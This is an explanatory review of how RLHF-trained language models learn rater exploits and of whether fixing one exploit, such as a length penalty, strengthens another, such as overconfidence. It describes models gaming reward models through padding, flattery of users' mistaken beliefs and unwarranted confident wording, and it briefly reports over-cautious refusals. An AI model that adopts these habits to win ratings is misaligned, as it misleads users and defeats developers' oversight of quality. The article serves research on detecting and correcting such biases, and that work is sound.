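# Recurrence of Rater Exploits After Mitigation: A Finite Set of Biases or an Open-Ended Search

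## How ratings train a model and how a rater exploit is corrected

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Developers use it where no formula separates good answers from bad ones, as with advice, explanation or tone. RLHF did much to make chat assistants usable, but it also gives them unwanted habits, such as padding, bullet lists, praise for the user and more certainty than the facts support. A habit is a rater exploit if it raises a model's ratings without improving its answers. Developers can correct an exploit once they notice it, but another often appears afterwards, and it is an open question whether new exploits will ever stop appearing.

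### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, using sample answers. They then collect comparisons in which a person reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these choices to predict which answer raters would prefer. Finally, developers train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The first model is called the policy because it amounts to a rule for producing answers.

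Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include the rater's reasons, so a choice made for accuracy counts the same as one made for tidy layout.

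The policy is then trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, over questions $x$ and over the answers $y$ that the policy gives. KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from those of the starting model. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting, and the whole second term is the KL penalty. It is there because the reward model's score is only a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward, which is the quality developers want. Push hard enough on the proxy, Lambert explains, and true quality first improves and then declines.

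Two common methods skip part of this process. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The model writes N answers to a question, and the user gets the one with the highest reward score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and $\beta$ again limits how far the policy moves from the starting model.

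### How a slight tilt becomes a strong habit

In an invented example, someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One answer is "Ten minutes, then straight into cold water." The other gives the same advice, then adds that eggs come in different sizes and wishes the reader a pleasant breakfast. Raters pick the longer answer 55% of the time, and the starting model writes each version half the time.

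To reproduce a 55% preference for the longer answer, the reward model has to score it higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. The exact solution to the objective above multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so the odds of a long answer become $e^{0.2/\beta}$ to one. With $\beta = 1$, the policy writes the long version 55% of the time, which matches the raters' preference. The share rises to 88% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 99% with $\beta = 0.04$. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so the size of the difference doesn't matter. The user sees a short answer only if all N samples are short, which happens about 6% of the time for N = 4.

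Experiments have given results much like the egg example, although real training does not reach the exact solution and real answers differ in more than padding. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models that are small by today's standards on three sets of comparisons, with $\beta$ at 0.04. In WebGPT, a set of long answers to open questions, raters had preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs. After training, the average answer had grown from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. The shift towards longer answers accounted for 98% of the gain in reward, but for only about half of it on a set of technical questions.

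Part of the amplification happens before the policy is trained. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model learned very little from most WebGPT comparisons. The pairs it confidently got right were mostly those where raters had preferred the longer answer, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. The data favored longer answers by less than six percentage points, but the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72.

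A reward model can also learn a bias from little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on about 71,600 comparisons with every list removed, and it scored the answer with a list higher in 51% of test pairs, which is close to chance. Adding roughly 500 comparisons (0.7%) in which the answer with a list won raised that to 77.5%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, for a given question, training makes a habit more common exactly when the starting model's answers that show the habit have a higher average of $e^{r/\beta}$ than those that do not. A few very high-scoring answers can raise this average sharply, so a habit can become more common even when the reward model gives answers that show it lower scores on average.

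### Four exploits

Length is the best documented. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated in 2023 and found that, among answers to the same question, longer ones received higher ratings. A longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs, so length is an exploit only when the extra words add nothing, as in the egg example. A word count does not distinguish between these cases.

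Formatting covers lists, headings, bold type and emojis. In Chen and colleagues' data, lists and headings were also associated with higher ratings. To isolate the effect, Zhang and colleagues built pairs of answers that differed in only one such feature. GPT-4 Turbo, as the rater, chose the version with bold type in 89.5% of pairs and the version with emojis in 86.75%. In larger sets of comparisons, Zhang and colleagues found that human raters also preferred bold type and lists but did not prefer emojis, so whether a feature is an exploit depends partly on the rater.

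Flattery is part of what researchers call sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating users more than the facts warrant. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user states a wrong belief. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The correcting answers scored higher on average for most questions, but the agreeing answers scored higher for roughly 30 to 40% of them. On those questions, training pushes the model towards agreeing with the user's mistake.

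Confident wording is a problem when an answer sounds more certain than its content justifies. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they actually were. Lambert gives confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful as a standard example of over-optimization.

Some of these habits are easier to catch than others. A program can count words and bullet points, but spotting sycophancy or misplaced confidence requires knowing the right answer. Lambert similarly notes that verbosity and formatting habits in the data are easier to detect and mitigate than sycophancy.

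### Where developers intervene

A single-bias fix is a correction aimed at one named feature. Developers can apply such a fix at several points between the rater and the finished model.

The earliest place to correct an exploit is the comparison data. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On the technical questions, the policy's answers became shorter than the starting model's, and simulated raters preferred them to the uncorrected policy's answers. On WebGPT, the same change removed the link between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Developers can also add examples. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote rejected answers to make them wordier, vaguer or more flattering, and trained reward models to rank the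 rewrites below the answers raters had chosen. Averaged over five features, the reward models then contradicted the human majority 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%.

A more direct fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward, such as a fixed amount for every hundred tokens or for agreeing with a false claim. In the egg example, a penalty of 0.2 on the long answer restores the even split, and a larger one makes the policy's answers shorter on average than they were before training. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising. This penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and they warn that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may exploit its errors. Penalties can also make training fail. When Singhal and colleagues penalised length, reward did not improve on two of their three datasets.

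Developers can instead try to separate the feature inside the reward model. In one design, the reward model has two outputs, one for the feature and one for everything else, and developers train the policy only on the second. Another design estimates how much of each score comes from the feature and subtracts that amount.

Some corrections change only the evaluation, not the model. Leaderboards that rank models by win rate can estimate what those rates would have been if the answers had been equally long or similarly formatted. This gives developers less reason to pad their models' answers.

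The last option is to change the rater. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief that a sycophantic answer supports. They see a case for supervision by explicit rules or by other models. But models used as raters can have biases of their own. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

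### Two readings of a succession, and three other explanations

Biases often become apparent only after training, so developers commonly fix them one or a few at a time. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that this is unavoidable whenever quality has to be learned from ratings because it can't be checked directly. The resulting sequence of exploits can be interpreted in two ways.

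On the finite view, raters have a limited number of biases, the largest being for length, lists and flattery, and each fix leaves fewer or weaker ones. On the open-ended view, optimization keeps finding new biases, because two texts can differ in indefinitely many ways and a model can exploit any difference that goes with higher ratings. Only the finite view implies that exploits should become smaller and harder to find over the long run, and two or three fixes are too few to show whether this is happening.

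A sequence of exploits can also have causes that do not help decide between these readings. In bias substitution, the fix shifts optimization onto another spurious feature and true quality does not improve. For example, when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, answers got shorter but the policy became overconfident. In late discovery, the second habit was there all along, but no one noticed it until the first had gone. Overcorrection differs from both because the fix removes too much and lowers quality without encouraging another exploit. Users may experience the result as a new fault, such as a curt or needlessly contrary assistant, but raters are not rewarding it.

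One example from Zhang and colleagues shows how easily these can be confused. They tested a reward model before and after other researchers had corrected several of its biases, none related to formatting. Its preference for bold type was 95.5% before the correction and 77.5% after. Someone who tested only the corrected model might have mistaken this for a new bias, when it was an old one that had shrunk. The preference for lists, however, rose from 68.5% to 84%, which is off-target drift, a change in a feature the correction did not target. This drift might lead to substitution, but the researchers only scored existing pairs of answers and trained no policy on either version of the reward model, so their test cannot show whether a policy would have used more lists as a result.

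The examples that Bharadwaj and colleagues added improved the reward models on vagueness, jargon and length. On sycophancy, however, the models' disagreement with human judges rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, which they regard as overcorrection. The uncorrected models had already favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did. These results are for reward models and don't show whether a policy trained on the corrected versions would have given worse answers.

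To tell these explanations apart, developers have to plan measurements before they apply the fix. Measuring the second habit before the fix would show whether it was already present and only discovered later. A matched training run without the fix shows whether the fix caused the change. To separate substitution from overcorrection, developers have to track other spurious features in the trained policy and measure quality in a way that doesn't rely on the same raters. Even a proven substitution wouldn't show whether the set of biases is finite, because optimization pressure can shift from one bias to another whether there are a handful or an unlimited number.

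## Why removing one bias can strengthen another

A fix for length bias changes one term in the reward and leaves the reward model's other preferences alone. The policy's other habits can still change, because length varies with tone, detail and hedging in the answers it writes. Lamparth and colleagues published a formal account of this in May 2026. It gives conditions under which a fix for one bias changes another, and describes what a developer would have to measure to detect this.

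### The fix as a subtraction

The account starts from a list of features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$. Each turns a question and its answer into a number, such as a word count or a rating of how confident the answer sounds. It also needs audit data, the fixed set of answers on which developers test a reward model. On these answers, the developer approximates the reward model's score $\tilde R$ as closely as possible by a weighted sum of the features. The weights are the reward's linear reliance on the features:

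$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi \tilde R]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the column of all $K$ features and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the audit data. This is ordinary least-squares regression, so the entry for length is how much the score rises per extra unit of length when the other listed features stay the same.

A feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the question and all the other features are known. In practice, length often does not meet this definition, because the extra words can be useful. The account then treats length as relevant and does not count a shift toward it as a failure, so it tends to miss cases of substitution rather than report false ones.

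A single-bias fix is any change that brings the reliance on one feature closer to zero. The simplest version subtracts that feature's term:

$$M_i(\tilde R) = \tilde R - g_i\,\phi_i$$

On the audit data, the correction reduces the reliance on feature $i$ to exactly zero and leaves the reliance on every other feature unchanged. An audit of feature $i$ will always pass, because it uses the same data that the developer used to set the size of the correction. A length penalty has the same form as this correction, except that the developer picks the coefficient instead of estimating it.

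Lamparth and colleagues classify a fix by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, each at the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. They measure the change in average true reward and the off-target drift, which includes only changes in the averages of spurious features.

| True reward | No off-target drift | Off-target drift |
|---|---|---|
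| Rises | Success | Success with drift |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

### A worked example with three features

In the simplest case that Lamparth and colleagues solve, an answer is just a list of feature values, and the starting model's answers follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions) with mean zero and covariance matrix $S$. The reward is a weighted sum of the features with weights $c$. Multiplying a Gaussian by $e^{c \cdot y/\beta}$ moves its centre and leaves its shape alone, so the optimal policy is

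$$\pi^\star = \mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{Sc}{\beta},\, S\right)$$

Each feature's new average therefore includes one part from the reward's weight on that feature and another from each rewarded feature correlated with it.

Suppose the features are length, confidence and quality, each with variance 1 in the starting model's answers. The true reward is quality alone, but the reward model gives all three a weight of 1, and $\beta = 1$. The starting model's longer answers sound less confident, since hedges take up words, so the covariance of length and confidence is −0.5. Longer answers are also slightly better (+0.1), and confidence is unrelated to quality. These numbers are invented, but the formula gives the averages before and after a fix that sets the weight on length to zero:

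$$S\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&0.1\\-0.5&1&0\\0.1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.5\\1.1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.4\\1.0\\1.0\end{pmatrix}$$

The fix reduces average length, its target, from 0.6 to −0.4, which is below the starting model's average. But confidence doubles from 0.5 to 1.0 and quality falls from 1.1 to 1.0, a result labeled "harmful substitution" in the table.

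The reward model's weight on confidence is 1 in both runs. In the first run, the reward for length also lowered confidence by 0.5, because this model's long answers tend to hedge. The fix removed that effect, so confidence rose. Quality fell because the reward for length had been raising it by 0.1. In general, the fix changes every other feature by minus its covariance with length, times the weight removed, divided by $\beta$. If the weight removed was positive, the signs of two covariances are therefore enough to place a fix in the table.

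Suppose the developer now notices the confident tone and removes its weight too. With $c = (0, 0, 1)$, the averages become 0.1 for length, 0 for confidence and 1.0 for quality. The succession ends after two fixes only because the example has two spurious features, so it does not show whether succession ends in practice.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, adopt an earlier definition under which reward hacking occurs when training on an imperfect reward leaves true reward lower than it was under the starting policy. Neither the original run nor the corrected one meets this definition, because average quality stays well above the starting model's zero throughout. However, comparing the policies before and after the length fix shows that it made the answers worse.

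### When the features are uncorrelated

With all the covariances at zero and $\beta$ still at 1, the uncorrected reward moves the averages to (1, 1, 1), and removing the weight on length moves them to (0, 1, 1). The other two averages stay the same, so there is no drift. The table lists this fix as having no effect, even though it makes the answers shorter, because length is treated as spurious and so changing it makes no difference to the true reward. A developer who thinks readers are better off without padding has to count brevity as part of the true reward.

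The corrected policy also stays closer to the starting model. For these distributions, the KL divergence is half the sum of the squared averages, so it drops from 1.5 to 1.0. If the developer instead trains each policy to a fixed KL budget of 1.5, the squares must still add up to 3. Confidence and quality have equal weights, so each reaches $\sqrt{1.5}$, and the averages go from (1, 1, 1) to about (0, 1.22, 1.22). Confidence and quality both rise, although neither is related to length.

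This second calculation is an illustration, not a result from Lamparth and colleagues, but they analyse the effect behind it. Subtracting a feature changes the size of the reward, and at a fixed $\beta$ a smaller reward moves the policy less. They define a variant of the fix that scales the corrected reward back to its original size, and in this example the variant also gives 1.22.

The training method determines which calculation is closer to practice. In best-of-N sampling, the strength of selection depends only on the number of samples. With four samples from the uncorrelated model, the average confidence of the winning answer rises from 0.59 to 0.73 when length stops counting, again an increase of 22%. Some training programs divide each batch of rewards by its standard deviation. Dropping length lowers the standard deviation from 1.73 to 1.41, so the remaining terms also grow by 22% after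 the division. Training at a fixed $\beta$ without this division does not produce that growth.

Confidence can therefore rise after a length fix either because length was holding it back or because some of the optimization that used to go into length now goes into confidence. Only the second reason fits the common description of optimization pressure moving from one bias to another. In the correlated example, the first reason accounts for nearly all of the change. Holding the KL divergence at its original value would put confidence at 1.05 instead of 1.0, and quality would still fall from 1.1 to 1.05.

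The fixed budget also affects how to interpret a succession of exploits. In this example there are only two, and the first fix reduces their combined weight from 2 to 1.22. But it also raises the weight on confidence from 1 to 1.22, so a developer who stopped there would see a second exploit grow and might conclude that there would always be another. A second fix that removes the weight on confidence gives quality the whole budget, raising its weight to 1.73.

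### Drift counts in both directions

Under the table's definitions, any change in another spurious feature counts as drift, even a decrease. Suppose the starting model's longer answers sound more confident, so that the covariance of length and confidence is +0.5 instead of −0.5. Removing the weight on length then changes the averages for length, confidence and quality from (1.6, 1.5, 1.1) to (0.6, 1.0, 1.0). The fix reduces both exploits, with confidence falling by a third, and quality drops only because longer answers happened to be slightly better. This still counts as harmful substitution in the table because confidence changed and quality fell, although it is closer to what people would ordinarily call overcorrection.

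In the example of harmful substitution that Lamparth and colleagues use in their main proof, the two spurious features have a positive covariance, so the second one falls. The same is true of the harmful case in their simulations. But in their experiment with a length penalty on a real language model, confidence rose. Substitution is therefore evidence of a growing exploit only if the second feature moved in the direction that raters reward.

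Measured drift is never exactly zero, so a test needs a tolerance for each feature. Lamparth and colleagues suggest a margin based on sampling error, and they declare drift if any feature exceeds its margin. They don't adjust for the number of features, because they would rather raise false alarms than miss a substitution. False alarms become more likely as features are added. With ten independent features and a 5% error rate for each, at least one will appear to have drifted by chance in 40% of tests.

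### Why audit data cannot identify the outcome

In the worked example, the outcome depended on which features appeared together in the starting model's answers. Audit data usually come from another source, such as a public collection of answers by many models. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this makes it impossible to identify the outcome from audit data alone.

Their proof uses one reward model, one fix and one set of audit data, in which the three features are uncorrelated. It then considers four starting models that differ only in how the features go together in their answers. With the features named as before and $\beta = 1$, the fix has these effects:

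| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with drift |
| +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(Any small positive number could replace the 0.1 in the third row.) The audit data are the same in all four rows, including the score of every answer before and after the fix. Any statistic computed from them is therefore the same too, such as the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly or the correlation between reward and length. Knowing the true quality of every audit answer would not help, because the missing information is what the policy will write.

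Audit scores can still be useful, even though the theorem rules out a guarantee. It shows that some starting models would defeat any audit score, but not how often real ones do. It also relies on the audit data coming from a different source than the starting model. If a developer audits the starting model's own answers and knows $\beta$, the exact solution for the optimal policy gives how much more or less often that policy would produce each answer. Reweighting the answers by these ratios predicts both the drift and the change in quality.

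Reweighting the starting model's answers works only while the trained policy stays close to that model. In the first worked example, with $\beta = 1$, a thousand reweighted answers have an effective sample size of about 110 by the usual measure. With $\beta = 0.5$, the effective sample size is less than one, because the trained policy mostly writes answers that the starting model almost never gives.

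Even with a single starting model, tests based on rankings also miss changes in the scale of the reward. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but in the Gaussian example it moves the policy twice as far at a fixed $\beta$. A fix that shrinks or enlarges the reward can therefore change the policy without changing ranking accuracy.

The choice of audit data can also change the fix itself. In one simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, the targeted feature can stand for length. The reward was lowest for answers slightly shorter than average and rose for answers shorter or longer than that. The reward model and the starting model were the same in both runs, but the audit answers differed. When the audit answers were of average length, the fitted line sloped upwards, and subtracting it produced harmful substitution. When they were much shorter, the line sloped downwards, so subtracting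 it added a reward for length and resulted in success with drift.

### What testing the trained policy can certify

A companion theorem shows that a developer can identify the outcome by also examining answers from two policies, one trained with the fix and one without. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by averages over these answers. The practical advice is to run best-of-N or a short round of training with the corrected reward, preferably from two unrelated starting models, and to report at least length, confidence and sycophancy along with quality.

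The theorem assumes that the developer can measure true reward on the new answers. In practice, developers usually have to use a substitute, such as accuracy on questions with known answers, and the test's result is only as reliable as that substitute. The test also compares averages, so a policy that became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones could show no drift.

The most important limit of such a test is its list of features. Lamparth and colleagues write that even a test of many features can certify only "no substitution within the measured panel". A policy could pass the tests for length, confidence and sycophancy while developing a bias that nobody had thought to measure. If the set of biases is finite, developers could in principle complete the list and certify that no substitution occurred at all, but if it is open-ended, every certificate is partial,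 however careful the test is.

### The precedent in image classification

Several years earlier, researchers had seen that correcting one problem in an image classifier could make another worse. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named the pattern after the arcade game in which hitting one mole brings up another. They built UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures that each show a car in the centre, a background and an object to the car's right. The task was to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each matched the type of car 95% of the time. A classifier could therefore do well while making little use of the car itself.

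Ordinary training gave 97.6% accuracy on pictures with the usual mix of matches. Li and colleagues then measured how many percentage points of accuracy a classifier lost when the background, the object or both did not match the car. They also tried group DRO, a training method that gives more weight to the kinds of picture the classifier gets wrong most often. The method needs labels for the background, the object or both to sort the pictures into kinds.

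| Training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Correcting for the background alone more than doubled the accuracy lost when the object was unusual, and correcting for the object alone doubled the accuracy lost when the background was unusual. Across this method and three others that use labels, the loss from the other shortcut grew in all eight runs with only one kind of label. With both kinds of label, all four methods reduced both losses, but accuracy on the usual mix of pictures fell, to 91.6% for group DRO.

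The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, had learned to associate a Chinese watermark with cardboard cartons. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture cut one model's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on pictures with altered textures, meant to reduce reliance on texture, increased the watermark's boost to accuracy on carton pictures from 30 to 36 percentage points. But ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per category, so the difference is three pictures.

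Li and colleagues also proposed a remedy: training a separate final layer for each shortcut and combining the layers' predictions. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The developer must know in advance which shortcuts exist, so this method too covers only the features on the list.

The theory in *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains how a correction can do this without making the classifier rely more on the other shortcut. It analyses a simple classifier in which each cue casts a weighted vote. Suppose the car's shape has 2 votes and the background and the object have 3 each. When only the object is misleading, the shape and the background outvote it by 5 to 3. After a fix removes the background's votes, the object wins by 3 to 2, and the classifier gets the picture wrong. The object still has 3 votes, but the fix has removed a cue that happened to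 be right. In the worked example of RLHF, the reward's weight on confidence likewise stayed the same while confidence rose.

Alavi also proves that removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst-affected group of pictures. In the voting example, when both the background and the object are misleading, the shape loses by 6 to 2 before the fix and by 3 to 2 after it. The UrbanCars results fit this, since the loss on pictures where both cues were unusual shrank in all eight runs with one kind of label, even as the loss from the uncorrected shortcut grew.

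RLHF has no such guarantee. Unlike a classifier, which labels whatever pictures it receives, a policy writes the answers that people judge, so a fix can change how often every kind of answer appears. In the worked example, correcting for length lowered the average quality of the policy's answers.

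## What appears when length and formatting are corrected in training

Lamparth and colleagues tested their theory by training a small language model with and without a length penalty. The penalised model wrote shorter answers, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and got more trivia questions wrong. Few other experiments have measured a second bias in policies trained with and without a fix. Most published results cover only length and overall quality, or only the reward model, so it is often unclear whether a fix caused the next bias or merely came before someone noticed it.

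### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-following model from Meta, as the policy and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading public model, as the reward model. They trained the policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which it writes several answers to each prompt, here four, and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every hundred tokens in the answer, and trained four models at each setting with different random seeds.

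They then tested the twelve trained models and the original. On 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz without answer options, each model answered and gave the probability that its answer was right, and another language model graded the answers. They also used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. To measure sycophancy, they challenged the models' answers and counted how often a model gave up a correct one. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

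| Measure | Original model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
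| Correct answers given up | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

RLHF without a penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change, not RLHF in general. The same tests had shown no such problem in the original model, so this was not an existing problem discovered late. The size of the loss is much less certain. With the strongest penalty, the interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52, so the loss could be a few points or nearly half the correct answers.

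Confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 72% of the time without a penalty, and about 65% of the time with the strongest penalty. MMLU accuracy held steady, and sycophancy did not change significantly.

### Redirected pressure or a side effect of brevity

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution. They argue that reward models favour confident wording and that a length penalty removes hedges. The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which a strong push towards brevity made the model worse at answering questions.

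The model became more overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and slightly higher confidence accounts for the rest.

Some of those errors may be answers with no usable guess. Lamparth and colleagues think more frequent refusals are unlikely, but they did not count them, and their calibration error may leave out some answers. To calculate it, they group answers by stated confidence and average the distance between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The result should not be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy if both are computed on the same answers, yet with the strongest penalty it is 0.41 and the gap is 0.43. This small discrepancy could arise if answers without a readable probability counted as wrong for accuracy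 but were left out of the calibration error.

There was also little verbosity to correct, since training without a penalty added only 12 tokens to the original 192. The weaker penalty removed all of that growth, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance. Clear damage appeared only with the stronger penalty, which left answers 22 tokens shorter than the original model's. That suggests overcorrection but does not prove it, because in the previous section's worked example, length fell below its starting value even though the fix had set the weight on length to zero.

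The reward model may not have favoured length much in the first place. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's developers had already curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose answers. In a separate test by Lamparth and colleagues, its scores correlated only weakly with length (0.13) among answers to the same general prompt. They set the penalty by hand and do not report how much weight the reward model placed on length during training. A penalty of 8 points per hundred tokens could have replaced a weak preference for length with a strong preference for brevity.

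In that case the penalty would not have shifted any optimization toward confidence. GRPO in its usual form divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation, so a penalty that dominates the scores leaves less weight on everything else. Confidence could still rise as a side effect of brevity if shorter answers tend to sound more certain. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the trained policy's more confident answers earned higher rewards. The training prompts were also general instructions, which rarely call for a stated probability, so the reward model would seldom have scored the kind of confidence that the test measured.

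Under the definitions in the outcome table, a side effect still counts as substitution if confidence is spurious. Lamparth and colleagues treat it as spurious, but stated confidence helped predict which answers were correct. Some of that link may only reflect differences in difficulty between questions, which their definition disregards. If confidence also helps predict which answers to the same question are correct, it is a relevant feature, and the result would count as overcorrection because the test found no change in any other spurious feature.

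Two further training runs could help to settle whether optimization moved from length to confidence. One would reward brevity alone, without a reward model. If confidence and errors rose by as much as before, the reward model's higher scores for confident wording would not be needed to explain the rise. The other would keep the length penalty but use a reward model that gives no credit for confident wording. The existing experiment, which used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, shows only that a length penalty can make a model less accurate and slightly more confident.

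### When shorter answers are worse

Earlier experiments also found that length corrections can lower quality, but they did not track other habits. Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by length, which worked well on technical questions but poorly on RLCD, a set of conversations in which a model had written both the better and the worse answers. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and simulated raters preferred the uncorrected policy. A length penalty on the same data had a similar result.

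*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the balancing on WebGPT and compared it with an adaptive method. The adaptive method's reward model has a separate output for length and learns from the prompt how much that output should count, so it can still reward a long answer when the question needs one. Lamparth and colleagues report that the balanced data led to a policy that lost more comparisons than it won, while the adaptive method led to one that won more than it lost.

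| Fix and data | Tokens before training | Tokens without the fix | Tokens with the fix | Comparisons with the uncorrected policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing, technical questions | 203 | 257 | 148 | Preferred in 57% |
| Balancing, RLCD | 59 | 94 | 82 | Preferred in 44% |
| Length penalty, RLCD | 59 | 94 | 72 | Preferred in 44% |
| Balancing, WebGPT | 198 | 261 | 125 | Won 25%, lost 45% |
| Adaptive method, WebGPT | 198 | 261 | 228 | Won 37%, lost 28% |

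On WebGPT, as in the GRPO experiment, quality fell when the fix made answers much shorter than the starting model's. But raters preferred the corrected answers on technical questions, even though these were also shorter than the starting model's, and liked them less on RLCD, even though they stayed longer.

The judges in these comparisons were language models, which may favour long answers. Singhal and colleagues also trained policies on a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. These policies beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on technical questions and 64% on RLCD, and policies trained on the learned reward models did about as well (58%, 58% and 63%). Length alone did not determine the judgments, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model brought a clear gain only on technical questions. Some of the loss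 on RLCD could still reflect a bias toward length, but that bias cannot explain why the judges chose answers of 148 tokens over answers of 257.

Bu and colleagues give a more specific reason to suspect overcorrection in the WebGPT result. On prompts where people had preferred the longer answer, balancing more than doubled the failure rate, so it had removed length that readers wanted. A comparison with an uncorrected policy suggests that balancing caused the loss, although that comparison rests on single training runs. Bu and colleagues did not measure confidence, sycophancy or formatting in the trained policies, so their results cannot rule out that one of these also increased.

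### Refusals after a length fix

In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied Singhal and colleagues' length penalty to three models with seven or eight billion parameters. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the win rate of the penalised policies still declined late in training, and Miao and colleagues identified over-cautious refusals as the remaining problem. They showed this with examples but did not compare the refusal rate with that of an unpenalised policy. The refusals may have been just as common without the penalty, so the study does not show that the penalty caused them.

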